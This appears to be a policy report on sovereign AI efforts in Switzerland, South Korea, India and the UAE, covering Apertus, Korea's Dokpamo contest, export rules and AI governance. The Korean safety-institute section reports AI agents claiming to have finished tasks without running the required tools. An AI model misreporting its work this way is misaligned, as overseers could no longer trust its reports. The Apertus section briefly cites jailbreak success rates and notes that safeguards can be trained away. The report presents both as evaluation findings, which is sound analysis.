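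The data rules probably explain only part of these gaps. The licence filter lowered scores by about three points on average, while Apertus trailed Llama by 30 points in mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point to a missing stage of training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Most of the other models had received this training. But nobody knows how well Apertus would have done with the text that the opt-outs removed, or with the licensed and undisclosed material that commercial developers use.

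Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, added that missing stage. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion more. Both can now take in images and audio and work with four times as much text at once (262,144 tokens). An optional thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Xu and colleagues report gains on nearly every test. The smaller model follows instructions better than any model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, but specialised models are still better at interpreting images and transcribing English speech.

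The best evidence on how Apertus compares with a current commercial model comes from Liip, a Zurich software agency. Liip runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions from the city's website, with one version on Apertus and another on OpenAI's models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares Apertus 1.5 with Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

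| Answers to real users | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,466 | 287 | 216 |
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Good | 40.2% | 59.2% | 86.6% |
| Faithful to the city's documents (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The new version gives more good answers and fewer acceptable ones because it declines to answer when it can't find the information. When asked for the mayor's name, version 1.0 gave the previous mayor's, version 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain it, and Luna answered correctly. Declining is better than misinforming a resident, but it leaves the question unanswered.

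Part of the difference comes from the software around the models. The Apertus chatbot uses a weaker search tool and receives half as much text from the city's documents, because Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token. When Liip put the same 20 questions to both systems, Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 out of 6 and Luna 5.15. Luna is a budget model, so the gap between Apertus and OpenAI's best model must be larger.

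### Users and critics

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and said that it couldn't answer basic questions. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, from September 2026, Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, responded that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. This describes the goal fairly, but the team had also released versions trained for conversation and recommended settings for a general chatbot, so people had reason to judge it as one.

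Another criticism is that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, as *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported. The Apertus team's own results support this. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes, the larger version scored 67.4%, against 72.0% for Llama 3.3. Publishing the data doesn't remove a bias, but it lets researchers look for its source.

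By September 2026 people had downloaded the models more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation can download a model repeatedly without ever using it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents on its own systems. This matters most to its migration office, because the documents there are sensitive and come in many languages. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. EPFL researchers have built medical models on it, and AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

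Companies are divided over Apertus. Artificialy, a firm in Ticino, often prefers it for translating between the national languages. "We're not doing charity," its head of deep learning, Damiano Binaghi, told Swissinfo. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project because it thought the model wasn't ready. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports a partnership that lets users of the Swiss company Proton's AI assistant volunteer feedback to help improve Apertus. A university project otherwise has little of this feedback, which commercial developers get from millions of customers.

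### What Switzerland gained

A cut-off like the one in June 2026 would not affect a downloaded copy of Apertus, Llama or Qwen running on a canton's own servers. Llama and Qwen both scored higher than Apertus in 2025, so a canton that cared only about continuity could have used either of them for free for translation or document search.

Switzerland also has a team that knows how to train a large model and a tested process for doing it again, which would matter most if free foreign models were no longer available. Apertus is too far behind to replace the best models in cyber-defence. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. The next version also depends on foreign hardware, because Alps runs on Nvidia chips.

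Switzerland's influence is limited to people who value openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said his programme chose Apertus because it needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Other developers can copy the opt-out procedure and use the Swiss training methods, which matched a standard design with 30–40% fewer tokens in a small-scale trial. The examples of adoption so far involve people building on the model, not large companies adopting its data rules. Swiss openness also does little to slow the race, because that would require the leaders to publish their own discoveries.

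Most of the commercial value has gone to users. Artificialy can sell services based on Apertus without paying for a licence, although Liip's costs show that a free model can be expensive to operate. Artificialy's sales don't finance the next training run, so the project depends on public computing time. It already uses a significant share of what is available, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that other people question the allocation. A government could most easily justify the spending as research, training and a public service for languages that the market neglects.

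### A model that nobody can recall

The Swiss team can publish a better version of Apertus, but it cannot withdraw the copies that people already have. This affects privacy as well as misuse. If someone asks the project to delete their personal data, the team changes its filters and leaves the data out of later releases. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, promises new parameters at least twice a year and advises everyone to update every six months, but nothing forces users to do so.

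Anyone with the parameters can also train the safeguards away, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues openly accept. They tried to keep harmful material out of the training data, and in nine languages they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. They left it to whoever runs the model to guard against determined attempts to get round its refusals. On HarmBench, a test of dangerous requests, the larger model gave harmful answers to 10% of direct requests and 36% of requests that used known tricks, compared with 25% and 42% for Llama 3.3.

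At this level of capability, the release adds little to what an attacker could already do. The first version scored 30.6% on the advanced science test, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. Someone who wanted help with a weapon or a cyberattack could download a stronger model from Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot AI instead. Before release, the team manually tested requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and found nothing it thought justified a delay. The builders ran these tests themselves, but their conclusion is believable because much better models are already available.

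Languages are the exception, because Apertus may be among the best free tools for writing, including propaganda, in languages that other developers neglect. The team identified this risk and tested for it by hand, but admits that its safety tests don't cover every language in the training data.

The comparison with stronger models will hold only while Apertus trails them. Ibrahim (2026) notes in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that the abilities that help an open model defend against cyberattacks can also help criminals, and both uses grow as the model improves. The project's roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Since July 2026, people have had to give an email address and accept a usage policy before downloading, so the team can see who took a copy but can't get it back. If the new version comes close to the best open-weight models, the team will need stronger evidence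 of safety before releasing it, ideally from testers outside the project.

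## South Korea: a state contest for national models

South Korea is choosing its national AI developers by elimination. In June 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT announced it would give competing teams chips and data, test their models about every six months, and drop the weakest until two teams remained. Koreans call the project Dokpamo, short for "independent AI foundation model". Unlike the Swiss team, which had never tried to match commercial models, the ministry wanted at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models from the previous six months, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

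### Chips, data and elimination

Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the support these teams received. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies, and shared most of it among all five. Paying for this material partly met the obligation to train on lawful data. The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The total budget was about $350 million, less than 0.1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory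 would cost.

Teams could earn up to 100 points in each round: 40 for benchmarks (standard tests of ability), 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user reviews. In the first round, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users tried services built on the models. The benchmark points came from widely used international tests, a Korean set from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), and tests matched to each team's own goals.

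### The originality rule

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI came last and left the contest. Naver Cloud scored high enough to stay in, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of originality.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that a team could use open-source tools but had to train its whole model from newly initialised weights, the numbers a model learns in training. No outside licence could restrict the result. Naver had taken its encoders, the components that turn images and sound into a form a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen models and left their weights unchanged. It argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the system. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, replied that this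 explanation had arrived too late to count, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver accepted the decision to cut it and did not reapply.

Ryu said the guidelines contained examples and that the ministry had explained them at briefings. Kan and colleagues say the rules were unclear and that the ministry settled the point only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry promised more detailed guidance on "from scratch" for the second round, which gives their account some support.

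The rule adds little protection against a cut-off, since a downloaded encoder keeps working. But it makes a team prove that it can build every part of a model. Disqualification was a heavy penalty for using a part that Naver said it could replace. The ministry later considered awarding points for different degrees of originality, which would have let a strong team with one borrowed part stay in the contest.

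### The index leader finishes last

With only three teams left, the ministry held an extra competition for a fourth place. Motif Technologies, which had fewer than 30 staff and had raised $17 million, won it in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that its model, Motif 3, has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion at a time, which keeps running costs down. Kan and colleagues put the cost of the computing at about $15 million, including experiments.

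In the second round, 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Motif 3 scored 47 on it, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August, even though its model had the highest of these four scores.

The ministry published only averages and gaps, but Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's scores. Subtracting those scores from the four-team totals and dividing by three gives the average for the three remaining teams.

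| Part of the evaluation | Motif | Average of the three survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts (35) | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users (25) | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total (100) | 65.8 | 69.9 |

The ministry divided each model's index score by four, which cut Motif's lead over LG from 16 points to four. If it had instead given the best model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would still have finished about half a point below the survivors' average, but it might have beaten one of them.

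Motif lost more points on the users' marks. If users had rated it as highly as they rated the other three on average, its total would have been 70.5 and it would have gone through. The ministry had added 185 members of the public to the specialist users for this round. Ryu said the differences were small in every part of the assessment and that none decided the result alone. Kan and colleagues object that testers could see whose model they were using and may have preferred names they knew. They add that the experts marked qualities such as "ecosystem impact", on which a large telecoms company starts with an advantage over a firm of 30 people.

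Motif filed an objection asking for detailed scores and a reassessment, but said it was not trying to return to the contest. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports the ministry's answer that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance and that practical use counted as well as performance. The ministry had also asked Artificial Analysis about suspicions that one team had trained its model to do well on the index. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) reports that the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

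Usefulness should count in the scoring, since a national model that people dislike using is a poor investment. But users also respond to the website and search tools around a model. Experts quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) want the third round to record exactly which version and software people tested, and to measure things that others can check, such as response time and running cost. One of them would limit a foreign index to 20–30% of the marks, so that Korean public money isn't spent on improving a foreign ranking. The index already counted for 25%.

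### Did the contest close the gap?

No Korean model came near the 95% target in August. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the index, and a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the target, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif reached 75% of the top score, and the three teams that stayed in the contest reached between 49% and 59%. These percentages are only a rough guide to ability, because a point near the top of the index may be much harder to gain than one near the bottom.

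It is harder to say whether the gap narrowed, because the first round used different tests. LG's team led on benchmarks in January and came last of the four on the index in August. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, prefers another measure, Stanford HAI's count of "notable" models, which put Korea third in 2025 with eight, after the United States and China. That count doesn't measure how close Korea's models are to the best. Bae acknowledged in the same post that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*).

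The contest did uncover talent that the government would otherwise have missed. A ministry picking one national champion in January 2026 would probably have picked LG. Seven months later Motif, a start-up that had not been among the original five, had the best Korean model on the index after spending about $15 million on computing. The ministry then stopped supporting Motif. Ryu said the company could apply to other programmes but would get no special help, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

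The elimination format has drawbacks beyond wasting the losers' work. Several teams use public computing for similar training runs, and each has to finish something presentable twice a year, which discourages research that takes longer. Ryu admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated, although he called this unavoidable when chips were scarce. Bae questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense in a field that changes every three to six months.

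### One large project beside the contest

In October 2026 the government announced a second programme, for frontier AI. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had changed the competition and raised new cybersecurity threats. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) and take a share in the developer, possibly through a new company owned by several firms. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion would buy training data. The 3.9 trillion won comes to about $290,000 per chip, roughly three times what Leicht allows for an earlier chip and its share of a data centre, so it presumably covers more than hardware.

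Private investors would have to match the public money to reach a total of about $7 billion, which is only 1.4% of Leicht's budget. The 10,000 chips are also far fewer than the roughly 3 million that Leicht says one American laboratory has scheduled. Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, and hopes instead to equal the best Chinese open models.

According to Ryu, the contestants said that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, argues that if the new project succeeds, companies and public offices will use its model and ignore the contest's winners, so the government might do better to concentrate its funding. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its target first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also warns against buying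 the same data twice. Both spoke to Lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

Bae replies that the programmes serve different needs. Many factories and offices need a model that is cheap, fast, secure and specialised, and a huge model may be none of these. He is probably right about the demand, but Korean models may not be needed to meet it, because companies can already adapt free Chinese ones. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticised the change of plan more bluntly. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had also been advancing when the contest began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

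A single project would also give up the contest's main strength, because the government would have to choose well at the start. Its first ranking in January shows how easily it could choose badly. Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance to apply, and *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that companies outside the final two can compete for the money.

At the start of December 2026, the contest was in its third round, and LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were each due to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry planned to choose two finalists in mid-February 2027. It also planned to invite applications for the frontier project in December, as soon as the National Assembly approved the budget, so companies would have to apply before they knew who had won the contest. The project was due to start in March.

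The public was due to get free AI services sooner, on 15 December. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao were preparing the services, which run on domestic models, under the name "AI for all". According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), Bae promised services as good as those of global companies, and agents that connect to government systems.

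### Where safety entered the scoring

Safety counted in both rounds, but probably for very little, though the ministry did not publish its share of the score in either. In January it was one of five subjects in the NIA's benchmark, alongside mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. That benchmark was worth 10 points out of 100, so safety was worth two if the subjects had equal weight. In August the NIA's tests were worth 15 points and again included safety.

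The index didn't fill the gap, because none of its nine tests measures whether a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the tests, which cover subjects such as office work, coding, physics and factual accuracy. The experts could reward caution, and they credited LG with a clear commitment to safe and trustworthy AI, but that judgement was part of a broader score.

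By contrast, teams had to meet an originality requirement to stay in the contest. The ministry removed Naver for reusing two encoders, yet it appears to have set no minimum score for safety. A minimum matters because the contest required teams to open-source their technical components, and all four released their models in July, before the August results. As with Apertus, nobody can recall them, but the immediate danger was small because stronger models were already free to download. That reason would no longer apply if the frontier project reached its goal. The programme already disqualifies teams on other grounds, so it could easily require models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before release.

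### What the safety institute tested

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened within a state research institute in November 2024, could run such a test. It evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. Except for Kakao's Kanana, it published little more than the models' names and the subjects of the tests, so outsiders could not learn how each model had done. 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that some in the industry suspect the institute didn't want to expose the gap between foreign models and those in the state's contest.

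In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed results, from a joint study with Singapore's safety institute. The two institutes gave AI agents ordinary office tasks and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Agents that did their tasks well did not necessarily handle data safely. Some also claimed to have finished a job when they had not run the tools it required. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so buyers could not tell which products to avoid. The findings matter for "AI for all" because its agents will connect to government systems that hold citizens' records.

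The institute's work has since shifted toward the most serious risks. In October, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) described tests of models' abilities in cybersecurity and national security, and of how agents behave when acting on their own. The institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June to share testing methods. A day later, the ministry signed one with Anthropic on testing agents and sharing information about cyber threats. At the time, the American order still barred Koreans from Anthropic's two newest models.

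The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has promised to publish nearly everything from now on unless the company concerned refuses. The institute may have to allow that exception to get access from private foreign developers. The government has more power over teams that train on public chips, and it could make publication a condition of the grant.

### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the contest's first results. The Act applies to domestic companies and to foreign ones that serve the Korean market, but exempts AI used only for defence or national security. It also gives the safety institute its legal basis. Its main duties apply to three kinds of AI system.

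| System | Main duties |
|---|---|
| High-impact AI, such as systems used in healthcare, energy, hiring, lending and public services | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records |
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces |
| Very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry |

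The government decree that fills in the Act's details sets the threshold for very large models at 10²⁶ calculations, which is too high for the contest's models to reach. If a B200 chip performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a real training run, 1,000 of them would do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ in six months, a seventh of the threshold. The frontier project's 10,000 chips, however, would reach the threshold in about four months even if they were no faster than B200s.

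The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would face a fine only if it ignored an order to correct this. Each team in the third round receives chips that would cost about 40 billion won to lease for six months, more than 1,300 times the largest fine. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt.

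The Assembly passed the Act half a year before the ministry launched the contest, which complicates the claim that the race weakened the law. The Act, which merged 19 bills, was also an industrial policy from the start. Alongside its safety duties, it commits the state to supporting research, training data and data centres. Supporters can fairly say that the safety duties might not have passed so early without these promises to industry.

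The argument that ambition weakened the law is stronger for the government's later decisions. It set the computing threshold and the grace period while spending public money to produce national champions, and both choices spared those companies. A cautious start is defensible for a new law, particularly for start-ups with few lawyers, but harder to defend for a $7 billion project with a national-security purpose. The ministry runs the contest, oversees the safety institute and enforces the Act, and the state plans to own part of the frontier developer. If that developer's model fails a safety test in 2027, the ministry will have to decide whether to delay its own project.

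## India and the United Arab Emirates: national AI on foreign chips and capital

South Korea disqualified Naver from its contest for reusing two Chinese encoders, but India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are much less strict about where the parts of their national AI programmes come from. Both rely on American chips and welcome American cloud companies, and both try to gain influence in return. India offers a market of more than 1.4 billion people and a large supply of engineers, while the UAE offers capital, energy and political alignment with the United States. In 2026 the two countries agreed to put a supercomputer in India, using Emirati money and American chips.

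### India has cheap chips and too few users

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that 45.68 billion rupees of this, or 44%, was for computing. The whole budget is less than a dollar per Indian and about 0.25% of what Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory would cost.

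Private companies supply the chips, and the Indian government subsidises their use by researchers and start-ups, who pay about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. *India, UAE partner on AI sovereignty to bypass Google, Microsoft* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the programme had 34,000 Nvidia chips in June 2026 and aimed for 100,000 by the end of the year. Outlook Business' *Govts and tech firms are expanding AI infra* puts the number available at more than 38,000.

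India wants AI mainly for public services. Chatham House lists healthcare, agriculture and the country's many languages among India's priorities. Sarvam AI, one of the companies the mission chose to build Indian models, presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Rhodium Group's October 2026 study *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that Indian attempts to build frontier models from scratch have struggled and that Chinese models look attractive as a starting point.

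Rhodium also finds that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it. More than three-quarters of the mission's chips reportedly stand idle, even at the subsidised price, so for now India seems to be shorter of users than of chips. A start-up that rents a cheap chip still has to bring its data together, connect its model to a bank's or hospital's systems and keep it running, which Outlook Business considers harder than getting the chip.

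Private investment far exceeds the mission's funding. Microsoft has promised to invest $17.5 billion in India, Google $15 billion and Amazon $12.7 billion. Rhodium counts more than $300 billion of data-centre commitments in a year, which it attributes partly to low building costs and a 20-year tax holiday. Because Indian demand is weak, these centres will mostly serve customers abroad.

### The Emirates build for American companies

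The UAE has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. Two Abu Dhabi companies handle much of the work: G42, which builds and runs AI systems, and MGX, which invests in them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both.

Their largest project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, whose main customer is OpenAI. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. At Leicht's estimate of 3 million chips for 5 to 6 gigawatts, Stargate UAE could run 500,000 to 600,000 chips. The full campus would nearly match the computing power he thinks one leading American laboratory has scheduled.

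i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) finds that the UAE isn't trying to match the best American models or chips. It does train smaller ones. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model that it first built on Alibaba's Qwen, in September 2025. That December the university and G42 released Nanda 87B, an open Hindi-English model for India.

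The Emirates stay behind the frontier and so don't compete in the race, but they still give one of its leaders more computing power. They have also promised Washington to match their spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. A government worried about the speed of the race would have to take both contributions into account.

Both countries depend heavily on Nvidia. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. The Emirates have also kept their ties to China. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent almost a decade building data centres and telecoms networks in the Gulf, and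 these are still operating.

### What Washington asks in return for chips

American officials long feared that chips sold to the Emirates would end up helping China. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approval depended on both companies meeting security and reporting requirements.

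A broader rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It keeps the licence requirement for sending the most advanced AI chips to the UAE but exempts the recipients on a list. American law formally requires a licence to send these chips to any country, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain destinations and for companies whose parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

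| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No |
| MGX | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list |

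If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by April 2027, they must apply again to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define what becoming American would involve.

Sellers do most of the checking. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to confirm that the recipient and every end user are on the list, screen all parties against sanctions and keep records. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that being listed doesn't override separate bans on dangerous uses or blacklisted users. The Commerce Department also stations export-control staff in the UAE, who work with local authorities to look for smuggling.

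It is hard to know how well this works. The headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) refers to G42's history of technology transfers to China, but the article calls the transfers alleged. It also reports that the head of the export-control agency considers enforcement understaffed. An inspector can see whether a chip is still in Abu Dhabi but may not be able to tell who is using it over the internet. Rhodium expects Chinese developers to rent spare capacity in India as long as American controls on remote use have gaps.

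The conditions concern who receives the chips and whether the chips stay where they are sent. The rule doesn't limit the number of chips or require safety tests for the models trained on them. The department's stated reasons for easing controls are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the Emirates' status as a major defence partner and their support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. No other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has the same privileges, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

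The promise to MGX drew particular criticism. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. A later administration could withdraw the promise.

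### One supercomputer, layer by layer

The planned machine, Condor Galaxy India, will consist of 64 systems from the American chipmaker Cerebras. It will join the IndiaAI Mission and be open to public and private users, according to PMIndia's *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026). G42 and the Indian government's computing centre, C-DAC, signed the agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2026. Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy* describes the agreement as the final commercial framework. The Indian government's summary, *List of Outcomes* (2026), calls it a term sheet, which normally sets out the main points of a contract still to come.

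| Layer | What the parties have said | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Emirati capital pays for the machine | The price, and what India gives in return |
| Chips | Cerebras supplies them | Terms for spare parts and upgrades |
| Location | India | Who owns the hardware once it is there |
| Operation | G42 installs, runs and maintains it, in partnership with C-DAC | Whether C-DAC could run it alone |
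| Data | Indian rules apply | Whether foreign courts could reach the operator |

The machine's advertised speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of one or two thousandths of an exaflop, depending on how the manufacturer counts, so the new machine would equal roughly 4,000 to 8,000 of them. That is a large single installation for India, but much less computing power than the mission already has. Cerebras designs its chips to run finished models quickly, which fits India's plans for public services, while Nvidia's best chips are stronger for training, Ghosh reports.

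Emirati money makes the deal attractive to India, but neither side has published the terms. G42 declined to tell Ghosh the price or who would own the machine. Elsewhere, it describes a worldwide network of AI centres that it "builds, owns, and operates" for governments, with India as the first customer. If G42 owns the Indian machine, India will be getting a service hosted on its soil rather than an asset of its own.

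Joshi writes that Indian rules require the data to stay in the country, but Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, told Ghosh that Indian law lets companies send personal data to all but a short list of countries. Kerry is right about the general law, so the guarantee that data will stay in India depends mainly on the contract, which the public cannot read. The planned research includes health and genomics, where a leak would do lasting harm.

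Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data that they store abroad. If G42 and Core42 become American companies to keep their privileges under the American chip rule, those authorities could demand data from the operator of a machine that India accepted partly to reduce its dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

At least four parties could stop the machine or slowly disable it. India controls the site and the electricity. G42 could withdraw its operators. Cerebras could stop supplying parts and technical support, and Washington could order it to stop. The installed chips would keep working until something broke. India would be much better protected if C-DAC's engineers learned to run the machine themselves and kept spare parts in the country.

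### India's voluntary guidelines

G42's promise to follow Indian rules is only as strong as those rules. The AI Governance Guidelines, which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, set out seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Where other considerations are equal, the guidelines favour responsible innovation over caution.

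India's AI Governance Guidelines propose three bodies: a governance group drawn from ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise the group, and the AI Safety Institute to do research and testing. Existing regulators, such as the central bank, would still enforce the rules in their own industries.

The guidelines conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law yet, because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover much of the harm. They recommend that companies voluntarily assess risks, publish transparency reports, handle complaints and report incidents to a planned national database. Some narrower duties are binding, including a requirement from February 2026 to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.

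The guidelines are no stricter for models the state pays for than for private ones. As in South Korea, the government could make safety tests and published results a condition of cheap chips, without a new law. The AI Safety Institute could run the tests before a ministry used a model to answer questions about pensions or crop insurance, for example. A developer that refused these conditions could still rent chips at the market price.

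A voluntary approach has advantages in a country with many small start-ups and few specialists in AI law, and it is easy to revise. But it gives villagers little help if an automated system wrongly removes them from a welfare list. The AI guidelines give them no new right to an explanation, though they can still use the courts or general complaint procedures.

### Does managed dependence work?

Joshi argues that most countries cannot realistically achieve complete AI sovereignty, but can avoid relying wholly on the United States or China by combining suppliers. She calls this strategic autonomy or "managed interdependence" and cites the supercomputer as an example.

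Using several suppliers improves a country's bargaining position with companies. India can now compare G42's terms with those of Microsoft and Google, and it has an alternative if Nvidia's chips become scarce or expensive. The Emirates have even more leverage over Cerebras, since G42 and the university in Abu Dhabi provided 86% of its revenue in 2025. But Chris Miller, who studies the chip industry at Tufts University, doubts that India can switch easily, because the American cloud companies sell software, tools and support along with their hardware.

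Nvidia and Cerebras are both American, so a single decision in Washington could affect both. According to an opinion article in Rising Kashmir, rules drawn up under President Biden would have limited India to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, half of what the IndiaAI Mission alone wanted by the end of 2026. The Trump administration dropped those rules in 2025, but it or a successor could bring limits back. A country that buys its computing from G42 would depend on both Abu Dhabi and Washington.

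Rhodium goes further and argues that India cannot stay neutral while it hosts foreign computing, uses foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies. Events in November 2026 support this. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India joined an American-led declaration on supply chains for AI, minerals and energy. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE, Israel and Qatar deepened their cooperation with Washington the same month.

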